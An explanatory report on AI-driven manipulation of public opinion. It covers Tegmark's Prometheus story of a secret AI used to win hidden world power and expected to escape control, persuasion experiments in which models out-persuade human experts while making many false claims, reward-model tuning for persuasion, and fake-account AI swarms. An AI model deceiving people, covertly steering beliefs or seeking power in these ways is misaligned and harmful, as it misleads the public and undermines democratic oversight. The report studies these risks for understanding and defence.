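# AI manipulation of public opinion on social platforms and the possibility of one dominant AI developer

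## The claim and the ideas needed to follow it

AI manipulation of public opinion means using artificial intelligence to change what large numbers of people believe or do, usually without their knowing who is behind the effort. The more modest worry is that governments, firms and political groups use AI to make propaganda cheaper and better. The larger worry is that one AI developer could use persuasion, or the technical lead that made it possible, to gain power over everyone else.

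A well-known fictional version of the large form opens *Life 3.0* (2017), a book by MIT professor Max Tegmark. Nautilus also published the story as *The Last Invention of Man*. In it, a company's secret research group, the Omega Team, builds Prometheus, a program that is mediocre at most things but very good at writing AI programs. They start it on a Friday morning. Within an hour it has redesigned itself once, and by nightfall it can earn money. The Omegas use thousands of fictitious names to put it to work on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, where it earns more than two dollars for every dollar they spend on rented computers. At about $1 million a day, they stop expanding this work to avoid attention and start making animated series, which they sell through a media company with fake suppliers in remote towns. Three months in, revenue passes $100 million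 a day.

The Omegas move into news next, and within a year they run free channels around the world, without advertising and at a deliberate loss. In divided countries they give each political faction its own channel, under a different apparent owner. At first they aim only to win trust. About two years after the launch they begin the phase they call persuasion, using documentaries, films and personalised online courses in which each video shifts viewers' opinions slightly and makes them want to watch the next. Support grows for seven slogans, including democracy, tax cuts and open borders, and most of the seven reduce the power of states. Parties that adopt the slogans win landslides with candidates Prometheus picked. A federation of Omega companies, the Humanitarian Alliance, ends up functioning as a world government, and almost nobody outside the team knows who runs it.

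The story depends on many separate things going right, and few of them concern persuasion. By the time the Omegas try to change anybody's politics, they already own the best AI in the world, a business empire and the most trusted news channels. Their research lead came first and funded the rest. The story also assumes that the team keeps control of its AI, Prometheus, but according to *Prometheus Wired*, Impett's review of the book, Tegmark insists that it would escape their control sooner or later.

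### Seven claims

The Omegas barely use social platforms. They come closest with a plan, later abandoned, to have Prometheus pose online as human fans of a computer game. If social platforms and chatbots replace their television channels, the argument consists of seven claims, any of which could be false while others are true.

1. AI can persuade: a conversation with an AI system, or a text it has written, changes people's attitudes by an amount that matters. People may be hard to move, however good AI becomes at mathematics or programming.
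2. Somebody can deliver that persuasion to millions of people on social platforms, and keep delivering it. A model that wins arguments in a laboratory is of little use to someone whose accounts nobody reads.
3. Whoever controls a platform's feed ranking, meaning the automatic choice and ordering of the posts each user sees, can move opinion by changing it. This could hold even if humans wrote every post.
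4. A company can steer beliefs through the answers its AI gives. That requires a model slant, a consistent lean on contested questions, and it also requires users who follow the lean instead of noticing it and going elsewhere.
5. One company will gain most of the AI market. If several companies share it, a slant in one company's model reaches only that company's users.
6. AI that does AI research will carry one company so far ahead that rivals cannot catch up. In its extreme form this is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Market share does not settle the matter, since Prometheus had no customers of its own when it pulled ahead.
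7. The holder of such advantages can convert them into political power, in spite of courts, armies, voters and competitors. A company could have the best models and the most users and still have to obey the law.

Dominance does not require all seven. A company with a large enough research lead might gain power through money or weapons without persuading anyone. A platform owner could sway an election through its feed without any lead in AI. And if AI persuades well and operators can deliver its messages widely, those two conditions are enough for a great deal of manipulation, even if no single company becomes dominant.

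The order in which AI gains these abilities also matters. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, stated the worry early, in a post on 25 October 2023 that University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces. He expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", which he said might lead to "some very strange outcomes". The press reported the post within days, including Lee (2023) for Fox News in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*. If Altman is right, the Omega sequence is reversed, and strong persuasion comes before anyone has a Prometheus, perhaps while several companies are selling it.

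Altman's post is a forecast. He attached no evidence and did not define "superhuman", which could mean at least two things. An AI system might out-argue the best human persuader in a single conversation, or it might persuade no better than a competent canvasser but be superhuman in scale, talking to ten million people at once.

Two years later Altman described a version in which nobody intends to manipulate anyone. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, recorded in October 2025, he imagined the whole world talking to one model that keeps learning from those conversations and "subtly convinces you of something". The host, Tyler Cowen, answered that as a professor he finds people pretty hard to persuade, and Altman said he hoped that was right.

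### Models and agents

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce more text. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, build these programs. A model consists of layers of small processing units, joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. During pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer and penalising those they do not. Post-training is one place where a slant could enter, by design or by accident, because someone has to decide what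 counts as a good answer to a political question.

Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organisations do it. Using one is far cheaper, and there are two main ways to do so. A customer can rent access to a model that the developer keeps on computers it controls. Requests go over the internet, so the developer can filter what goes in and out or close an account. Or the customer can download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone may copy and run, in which case the developer can't shut it off.

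Other developers can still copy some of a closed model's ability through distillation, which means training a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation does not by itself advance the state of the art, because it depends on a stronger model that already exists, but it helps others follow.

An AI agent is a model plus software that lets it plan, remember and use tools such as a web browser. A plain chatbot writes a post when a person asks for one, while an agent with a social media account could also publish the post, read the replies and choose what to write next. An AI swarm consists of many such accounts with lasting identities, a common goal and little human oversight.

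### How a platform chooses posts

X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because it has published code for its main feed. As X describes the process, the software gathers candidate posts from two sources, the accounts a user follows and the rest of the platform. A model then estimates how likely this user is to react to each post in various ways. The final score is a weighted combination of those estimates:

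$$\text{score} = \sum_{a} w_a \, p_a$$

Here $p_a$ is the predicted probability that the user takes action $a$ (a like, a reply, a click on "not interested") and $w_a$ is the weight the platform gives that action. Posts with higher scores appear nearer the top.

The owner's choices enter the ranking through the weights. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a like counts 1, a reply counts 10 and "not interested" counts −20. Post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply; post B has a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply; both have a 0.5% chance of "not interested". A scores 0.10 and B scores 0.24, so B ranks higher. If the owner cuts the weight on replies from 10 to 1, A scores 0.01 and B scores −0.03, so A ranks higher. No one has deleted a post or touched an account, and users can't easily tell that anything changed. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed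 us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, written about an earlier release of the code, notes that platforms tweak their weights frequently.

Publishing the code gives outsiders only limited help. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that Elon Musk, X's owner, promised in January 2026 to release the code and to do so again every four weeks. But the model that makes the predictions is derived from Grok, the language model of Musk's AI company xAI. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, finds it unclear what role Grok plays in deciding which posts come first. Critics have accused Musk of increasing his own reach, and under the previous management many conservative users believed that the platform was limiting theirs.

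### What an influence operation is

An influence operation is an organised attempt to shift public opinion or behaviour while hiding who is behind it. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) use nearly the same definition in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, a joint study by researchers at OpenAI, Stanford and Georgetown. They note that the message may be true, since the deception can lie in who is speaking, and that the operator, the person, company or state that runs the operation, may be anyone. The Internet Research Agency in Russia ran accounts that posed as Black Americans and as conservative activists. In 2020 Facebook suspended fake personas that it linked to Brazilian lawmakers and to the staff of Brazil's president. An operation does not have to persuade anyone, since some operators only want to stir up people who already agree, or to flood a conversation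 so that an awkward story goes unnoticed.

Goldstein and colleagues list four requirements for an influence operation that uses a language model. Somebody must have built a capable model, the operator needs reliable access to it and a way to distribute the text, and the text must affect what the audience believes. Defenders can intervene at each of these points. Developers can restrict who uses their models and for what, platforms can demand proof that an account belongs to a person, and schools can teach people to read sceptically. Goldstein and colleagues expect no single measure to be enough.

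### Three actors, two outcomes

An outside operator has to rent or download someone else's model and get onto someone else's platform, usually with fake accounts, so two companies are in a position to stop him. A platform owner needs no fake accounts because it controls the platform's ranking, moderation and accounts. Quiet changes to the ranking could fit the definition of an influence operation, but investigators would find none of the usual traces. A developer doesn't need to put anything into a feed, because users come to its chatbot with questions.

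One person can hold more than one of these positions, as Musk does with X and xAI. A state can hold any of them by running operations itself or pressuring a company.

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, ranks the actors who might use AI to seize power. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first, then democracies with strong AI, then undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies, including his own. In a passage that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) singled out, he writes that AI companies could "brainwash their massive consumer user base". He adds that they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and that much of what an AI autocracy would need is illegal, or at least very suspicious, for them to build.

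Widespread misuse by many operators and dominance by one developer are different outcomes, and the conditions that favour one can make the other less likely. Misuse spreads when capable models are cheap, downloadable and easy to copy. Those conditions also make it harder for a single developer to stay far ahead, and rival operators interfere with one another. Dominance is easier when one company keeps the best models under its own control, which also lets it refuse to serve propagandists.

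Safeguards against one of these risks can worsen the other. Amodei makes the general point that curbing some AI risks can make others worse. Tighter access to models hampers operators but leaves more control with the few firms that grant the access, while open release spreads control and makes operators' work easier. Goldstein and colleagues also suggest that developers protect audiences by offering AI tools that help people judge what they read. Someone who checks every post with a chatbot is harder for an outside operator to fool, but depends more on whoever trained the chatbot.

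## How persuasive AI is in conversation

The first of the seven claims is that AI can persuade people. Researchers can test this directly, and since 2024 they have run some very large experiments. In a text conversation of about 15 minutes, current models shift people's stated political attitudes by more than ten points on a 100-point scale, and in the largest head-to-head test so far they were more persuasive than human experts. However, most of the shift in attitudes disappears within a year, and nearly all participants were paid.

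### How researchers measure persuasion

In the usual experiment a participant rates how far she agrees with a political statement, from 0 to 100. She then has a text conversation with an AI system that has instructions to argue for the statement, and afterwards she rates it again. A second group, which a computer picks at random, goes through the same routine without the persuasion, often with a chat about something neutral in its place. The persuasive effect is the gap between the two groups' final averages:

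$$\text{persuasive effect} = \bar{y}_{\text{persuasion}} - \bar{y}_{\text{control}}$$

Suppose both groups start at 40, and the persuasion group ends at 53 and the control group at 41. The effect is 12 points rather than 13, because one point of the rise would have happened without persuasion. Random assignment makes the groups alike, apart from chance differences, in everything except what they talked about. The first rating isn't necessary for the comparison, but adjusting for where each person started makes the estimate more precise.

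An effect of 12 points is an average, so everyone may have moved by 12 points, or a quarter of the group may have moved by 48 and the rest not at all.

An easier method is to show people an argument and ask whether they find it persuasive. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) criticise OpenAI for relying mainly on such judgments when it classed its o1 model as a medium persuasion risk. They point out that how persuasive a message seems rarely correlates with how much it changes people's attitudes. The results below all come from before-and-after ratings or random comparison groups, except for one debate study in which outside raters picked the winner.

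### From conspiracy theories to candidates

The first result to attract wide attention concerned conspiracy theories, which psychologists had thought unusually resistant to evidence because they meet some need in the believer. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), believers discussed their theory with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which answered with evidence tailored to what each person had written. Belief fell by about 20% and was still lower two months later. This is a relative drop, so someone who began at 80 out of 100 would end at about 64. Costello and colleagues issued corrected data in September 2026, with 2,044 believers in the main analyses, and the 20% figure still holds.

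Most of the participants still believed in their conspiracy theories after talking to the chatbot. In the Science News article *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, Robbie Sutton, a psychologist at the University of Kent, said that the longings behind such beliefs remain, and compared a conspiracy theory to junk food that leaves the eater hungry. The experiment was also an easy case in one respect, because the facts mostly supported the model's arguments.

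*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, Nature, December 2025) reports experiments around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. The researchers randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The conversations changed candidate preference by more than video adverts typically do. In the United States, pro-Trump bots moved Harris voters towards Trump and pro-Harris bots moved Trump voters towards Harris, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024, since updated), a survey of the field, adds that part of the effect lasted for more than a month.

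Campaign adverts are a weak comparison, however, because they have little effect. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate that they move a candidate's favourability by 0.049 points on a five-point scale, roughly 1.2 points out of 100, and vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Participants in the election experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so it's unclear how far the results apply to a real campaign.

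### AI against human experts

Although AI has proved more persuasive than adverts, a skilled human talker might do just as well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most serious test of this. The team, from the UK government's AI Security Institute and several universities, released the paper in June 2026 and revised it in November. It reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people, whom the researchers recruited through Prolific, an online marketplace for paid survey participants.

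The first three experiments used ten stances on British policy. Software matched each participant with an AI model arguing for one of the stances, a human persuader who was online, or an AI that talked about a non-political subject. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person. The two sides had to take turns, and the participant could leave after the second turn. Attempts to persuade lasted a median of 14 minutes. The researchers disabled copying and pasting so that the humans couldn't insert AI-written text. The four experiments used Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

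The 295 human persuaders came from four groups: ordinary Prolific users, people who had come through a four-round online persuasion tournament, world-championship-level debaters, and professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm. The debaters each held about five practice conversations with real participants. The canvassers had a median of about 10,000 previous canvassing conversations, earned £140 an hour, and saw the issues a week in advance. Cash bonuses went up to £1,000.

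In the first two experiments, the AI models moved attitudes by an average of 13.9 points compared with the control group. The debaters moved them 6.0 points less than the AI did. In the third experiment, the canvassers moved attitudes by 6.9 points, 5.9 less than the AI they competed with. Both groups of laypeople were also less persuasive than the AI. Individual persuaders within a class differed surprisingly little, with a standard deviation of around 0.7 points, and none exceeded the AI's average.

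Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues then gave debaters a coaching tool, with which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them, go over their past results and see what the AI would have written at key moments. This narrowed the gap to 4.1 points. The same experiment handicapped the AI by limiting both the length of its messages and the speed of its replies to what the debaters had managed. Models follow instructions about length only loosely, so the researchers reset the target each day:

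$$\ell_t = \frac{\bar{E} - p_t \bar{M}_t}{1 - p_t}$$

Here $\bar{E}$ is the debaters' average message length, $\bar{M}_t$ is the model's average so far, and $p_t$ is the share of the sample already collected. If the debaters averaged 51 words and the model had averaged 60 over the first 40% of the sample, the next target would be 45 words.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
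|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

When limited to human speed and length, the AI only tied with the coached debaters. So its advantage in this setting comes mostly from how much it can write in the time, and little from skill at choosing words. Because the experiment limited length and speed together, it can't separate their effects. It also didn't test speech, where a person can say far more than 54 words in a minute and a half.

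The fourth experiment tested whether conversations could persuade people to donate money. The canvassing firm had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, so Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues chose that charity and had 18 of the firm's canvassers compete with Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it. Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The AI increased both the share of people who gave anything and the size of their gifts. This is good evidence that the effect reaches beyond survey answers, although it may be harder to persuade people to change their vote or set up a monthly direct debit than to give away part of a pound they have just received.

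### A debate that ended level

*This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports a more modest result. One model competed against 20 experienced debaters in 100 formal debates of six turns each, and five raters judged each debate. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 contestants. Raters scored it higher than the humans on presentation, including clarity and confidence, and about the same on convincingness, evidence and originality.

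The debate study used Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, well before most of the models in the expert contest. Its raters also watched two sides argue and picked a winner, whereas participants in the expert contest heard only one side and reported their own opinions. A debater loses marks for failing to answer a point, but a person chatting with an AI about housing policy may never notice that it has done so. The two results are therefore compatible, and the debate study gives reason to doubt that AI reasons about politics better than skilled people do. AI may just argue at greater length to people who aren't arguing back very hard.

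### What makes a model persuasive

To explain the AI's advantage, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues counted the claims that a fact-checker could test. The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation, and the slowed AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After they adjusted for it, the difference between AI and humans was too small to distinguish from zero. Participants' ratings were consistent with this. Slowing the AI lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each, while their sense of being understood fell by 7.

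The link between the number of claims and persuasion is still a correlation among group averages, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues leave open what explains it. Each claim might persuade people a little more, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a given person cares about. People may also just treat a long list as a sign of a strong case.

An earlier and larger project with the same lead author shows which choices by a model's maker or user make it more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. A 200-word text by GPT-4.5 moved readers by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people 3.6 points more than the text did. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* had found no clear advantage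 for interaction over a single generic message, with total effects of 2.5 to 4 points, but the larger study had far more participants and could detect smaller differences.

The size of a model helped only a little. They measured it as the amount of computation in pre-training, and each tenfold increase went with a gain of about 1.6 points:

$$\text{gain} \approx 1.59 \times \log_{10}\!\left(\frac{C_{\text{new}}}{C_{\text{old}}}\right)$$

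By this estimate, a model trained with a hundred times the computation of the leading models of May 2025 would gain about 3.2 points on a base of 10.6. Among the commercial models, the relationship between computation and persuasiveness was too weak to detect. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o had a larger effect (11.8 points) than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok 3 (9.1), though both of those models were probably trained with several times as much computation.

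Post-training made more difference than model size. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored only 8.6 points, though it was presumably the same size as the later version. OpenAI has not published what it changed between the two, and nothing suggests that it was trying to make the model more persuasive.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also tested two ways of training models specifically to persuade. One method trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, which had no measurable effect. The other used a reward model, a separate program trained on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind the most. At every turn the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest. They report that this second method added 2.3 points to a base of 7.3 on open-weight models. It lifted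 a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Leading commercial models gained only 0.6 points.

Operators would not need the richest developer's permission to use persuasive AI, because the effect does not depend on model size alone. A small open-weight model combined with a reward model achieves most of the persuasive effect of the largest models, and nobody can switch it off. Training the reward model requires thousands of conversations with a record of how far each person's opinion moved, and these are harder to obtain than the open-weight model. The AI Security Institute does not allow researchers to share such transcripts, partly because others could use them to train persuasion models.

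The easiest way to make a model more persuasive is to tell it how to argue. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested eight instructions, including one to use storytelling. Several of the eight came from research on human persuasion. Telling models to focus on facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain request to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than the plain request, and so did deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens and exchanges personal experiences.

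Personalisation was nearly the weakest method on the list, although it has worried commentators the most. Giving the model a person's initial opinion and reasons, or training it with details such as age and party, added 0.4 points on average to a base of 8.5, and no method of personalising added more than one point. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had already found that single messages GPT-4 tailored to the reader were no more persuasive than generic ones. A model in conversation can respond to whatever a person says, so some tailoring happens without a stored profile. A company's data on its users seems to add little to that, at least in one conversation, though none of these studies gave a model years of someone's private messages.

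### The cost in accuracy

The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Overall, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues rated 81% of the claims as accurate, using an AI fact-checker whose scores agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Accuracy fell similarly with GPT-4.5. When the researchers combined every method to maximize persuasion, they estimated that opinions shifted by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had initially disagreed. Close to 30% of the claims in those conversations were false or mostly false.

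False claims seem to be a side effect of supplying so many facts. A model that has to produce 25 facts in nine minutes apparently runs out of true ones that help its case. In one test, researchers explicitly told a Llama model to make things up, and it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand of MIT, who worked on both this project and the election experiments, told Science News.

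Audiences don't notice the errors. In the expert contest, the share of a persuader's claims that were wrong had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt that their partner had made things up, and people who heard false claims felt just as well informed. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues conclude that accuracy will therefore depend on whoever builds and deploys the model. Some of the models in their contest were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, so a persuasive model need not be inaccurate if its developer makes the effort.

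### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues followed up with the participants. In the three attitude experiments, 2,782 people rated the same issues again, a median of ten months after the conversation. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

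About a seventh of the AI's effect remained ten months after a single chat, on a subject the participants may not have thought about since. That is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers. But the uncertainty interval nearly reaches zero, and the researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, though they had preregistered the original experiments. When people who had talked to the AI or to a canvasser were given another £1 about four and a half months later, they showed no detectable increase in donations.

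Shorter follow-ups are consistent with a steep early decline. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues on whether undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents, support rose by about 13 percentage points after a chat with an AI and was still about 5 points higher five weeks later. The effect on conspiracy beliefs faded less, perhaps because evidence against a specific factual belief stays relevant in a way that a case for a policy doesn't. This is a guess, since no experiment has compared the two directly.

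Nobody has measured the effect of repeated conversations. A chatbot that people talk to every week could sustain a change in opinion if each conversation restored the points lost since the last one, but not if people stopped listening after the second.

### From one conversation to a population

To see what such an effect would do to public opinion, multiply three numbers:

$$\text{average shift} = \text{share reached} \times \text{effect} \times \text{share retained}$$

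If 1% of a population had one of these conversations, the population's average attitude would shift by 0.01 × 12.9 = 0.129 points on the 100-point scale immediately afterwards. Ten months later, the remaining shift would be 0.01 × 1.9 = 0.019 points. Someone would have to reach more than half the population to produce a one-point shift in the average that was still present after ten months.

These figures measure changes in attitude, not votes. A person who moves from 20 to 33 on a policy still opposes it, and one who moves from 45 to 58 now supports it but may not care enough to vote differently. Converting attitude points into votes would require knowing how many people are near the middle and how much the issue matters to them. A tiny shift among the right voters in the last week could matter in a very close election, but the formula gives no reason to expect a landslide.

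The weakest assumption is the share of people reached. Reaching one in a hundred adults in a country of 50 million would take 500,000 conversations. Chen and colleagues paid about five cents in computing costs for each chat. At that price the AI would cost about $25,000, but finding half a million people willing to talk to it would be harder.

Chen and colleagues borrow a distinction from the political scientist John Zaller, who divided persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. Laboratory studies measure only acceptance, since everyone in them has already received the message. To estimate the cost of getting people to receive it, Chen and colleagues advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations in which the user wrote at least one statement, or $3.68 each with computing included. They then assumed that a conversation persuades as well outside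 their survey as in it, where it raised support for the policy by 5 percentage points. Dividing $3.68 by 0.05 gives $74 per persuaded voter. Offering users $1 to take part reduced this to $53, and recruiting through Prolific reduced it to $48.

For comparison, they used unskippable YouTube video adverts, which cost $50 per thousand views, or five cents per viewer. They assumed a lasting real-world effect of 0.05 percentage points, which gives a cost of $100 per persuaded voter.

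The AI looks cheaper only because the estimate heavily discounts the video's effect and doesn't discount the chatbot's. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's laboratory effect remains in the field. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%, and the calculation uses the lowest. With the median, the video's effect would be 0.7 points and its cost per persuaded voter about $7. Chen and colleagues are open about both assumptions, and they report that people on Prolific engaged with the chatbot more than those who came from the adverts. The estimate also uses a generous definition of "persuaded voter", which is someone who newly agrees with a policy statement.

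In another respect, the study may understate how persuasive AI can be. In two experiments its chatbot, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and later 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than a teacher's three-minute video or real campaign adverts. Its instructions emphasised warmth, listening and personal openness, an approach close to the deep canvassing that performed poorly for Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. It wrote a median of 258 to 281 words per conversation, about as many as the AI in the expert contest wrote in each message. A chatbot that wrote more would probably persuade more of the people it talked to, though more of them might also leave before the end.

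Scale remains a problem under any of these assumptions. Prolific has around 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that talked to all of them would gain 5,500 supporters. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the advert that offered $1, and 73 of them (0.9%) wrote two or more statements. At that rate, a campaign could show the advert to every adult in the country and still not reach the 1% in the example above. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing it to 130 million Americans would produce about 57,000 new supporters.

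This calculation applies to someone who has to pay for each conversation. Developers of popular chatbots don't have to, because people already choose to talk to their models. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that 121 million people used the leading chatbots every day in March 2025. Developers could also gain power when other people use their models to argue against each other. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest that even if both sides can use the best models, whoever builds and controls those models can give one side an advantage by deciding which positions the models will argue for.

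### Paid attention and rival messages

Participants in the British experiments had the time, earned a fee and had agreed to discuss politics. The expert contest paid about £12 an hour. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues point out that their participants could collect the full fee after two turns but stayed for an average of seven, so the conversations must have held some interest. That is a fair point about people who had already sat down to do a survey, but it is weak evidence about people scrolling through a feed. In the Meta trial with the $1 offer, more than a quarter of the people who wrote one statement never wrote another.

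The AI's lead held in 45 of the 49 subgroups that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues examined, which suggests that it doesn't depend on one type of participant. However, all the participants had chosen to take part. People who avoid politics altogether are the least likely to spend 14 minutes discussing rent policy with an AI, but they may be easier to persuade because they have fewer opinions to defend.

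The experiments also leave out the opposing side, which people would hear from in a real campaign. Each participant heard one persuader argue one side and answered right afterward. If both sides had the same AI and reached equal numbers of similar people, their effects would roughly cancel. A side that reached more people or had a better model would have an advantage. The follow-up to the expert contest gives an idea of the gap if one side used AI and the other relied on people. Averaged over all the human persuaders, including laypeople, the AI's lead was 5.6 points per conversation at first and 1.5 points after a median of ten months.

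Opponents can also make an AI less persuasive by warning people that it is politically biased. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment that gave people such a warning before the model tried to correct their misconceptions. The warning made the model less persuasive, and people who read the stronger version were also less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again. Revealing that the persuader is a machine does little. Chen and colleagues had their chatbot pose as a human for some participants and identify itself as an AI for others, and found no difference in its effect.

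## How networks of AI accounts work and how they are detected

Persuading people one conversation at a time is expensive if the persuader has to find them first, as Chen and colleagues did with adverts. An operator can avoid that cost by using fake accounts to join discussions that people are already having. Fake accounts can also make one person's opinion look like a crowd's, which a single chatbot can't do.

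Probably no one yet has a large network of AI accounts that runs itself. As of October 2026, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) reports no clear evidence that fully autonomous networks are conducting influence operations at scale. So far there have been only tests of the components, computer simulations, and a covert field experiment on people who had not agreed to take part.

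### One round of an operation

Suppose an operator wants to turn the residents of a fishing town against a planned port. The operator first chooses a belief to change, such as trust in the port authority, and a group whose opinion matters. The operator then needs accounts with names, histories and habits that could belong to people in the town. These accounts write posts and reply to other people. The platform's feed ranking determines which residents see this content. Some residents argue with the posts, share them or mute the accounts, and the operator uses these reactions to adapt the message before starting again.

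An operation can fail at any of these steps. A post may never reach a feed, a resident may scroll past it, or a reader may find it irrelevant or unconvincing. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a simulation of such campaigns, records these stages separately so that nobody mistakes a large number of posts for a large effect.

### Bots, paid trolls and swarms

A copy-paste bot is a script that publishes set messages on a schedule. It costs almost nothing, but it can't hold a conversation, and its repetition makes it easy to detect. Paid human trolls can argue, joke and maintain false identities, but they need wages and sleep, and each can manage only a limited number of identities. Russia's Internet Research Agency employed such trolls, but on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and it had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. *How malicious AI swarms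 can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) cites this case to show how cost and slowness limit human operators, but adds that the agency also aimed to sow distrust.

An AI swarm would combine the bot's low cost with the troll's ability to converse. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, a group of 22 researchers and practitioners writing in Science in January 2026, define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties:

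- They keep lasting identities and memories.
- They work towards shared objectives but vary their tone and content.
- They adapt in real time to engagement, signals from the platform and what people write back.
- They need very little human oversight.
- They can operate on several platforms.

By this standard, many so-called swarms are something simpler. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues exclude a flood of AI-written posts, accounts that repost central messages on a schedule, and a person who uses a chatbot to run several accounts. They divide AI-enabled operations into four levels and treat the highest as speculative. At the first level, people use AI to write or translate posts. At the second, accounts have distinct personalities but people still direct them. At the third, agents change their messages and targets in response to reactions, with less supervision. At the fourth, agents also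 revise the campaign's intermediate goals.

Networks that combine people and AI are expected to appear before swarms run entirely by AI. People would supply local knowledge, established accounts and credibility, while AI would translate messages and generate many variations of them. An influencer who rewrites an AI draft in her own words is harder to expose than a fake account because she is a real person with a real following.

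### Which advances exist and which are forecasts

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues name five advances that could turn today's AI agents into swarms. The evidence for them is uneven.

| Advance | What it could add | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination without constant central command | One operator runs thousands of identities that adjust locally and synchronise from time to time | AI agents have settled on shared conventions in experiments; use in influence operations is a forecast |
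| Mapping of social networks | Accounts find receptive communities and take up their concerns | Mapping methods exist; infiltration by swarms is a forecast |
| Human-level mimicry | Slang, realistic photos and irregular hours defeat detectors built for copy-paste bots | People have rated AI-written falsehoods as more human-like than those by humans; evasion by a whole swarm is a forecast |
| Self-optimisation | Accounts test many versions of a message and spread the winners | Forecast |
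| Constant presence | Accounts stay in a community for a long time and gradually change its language and norms | Forecast |

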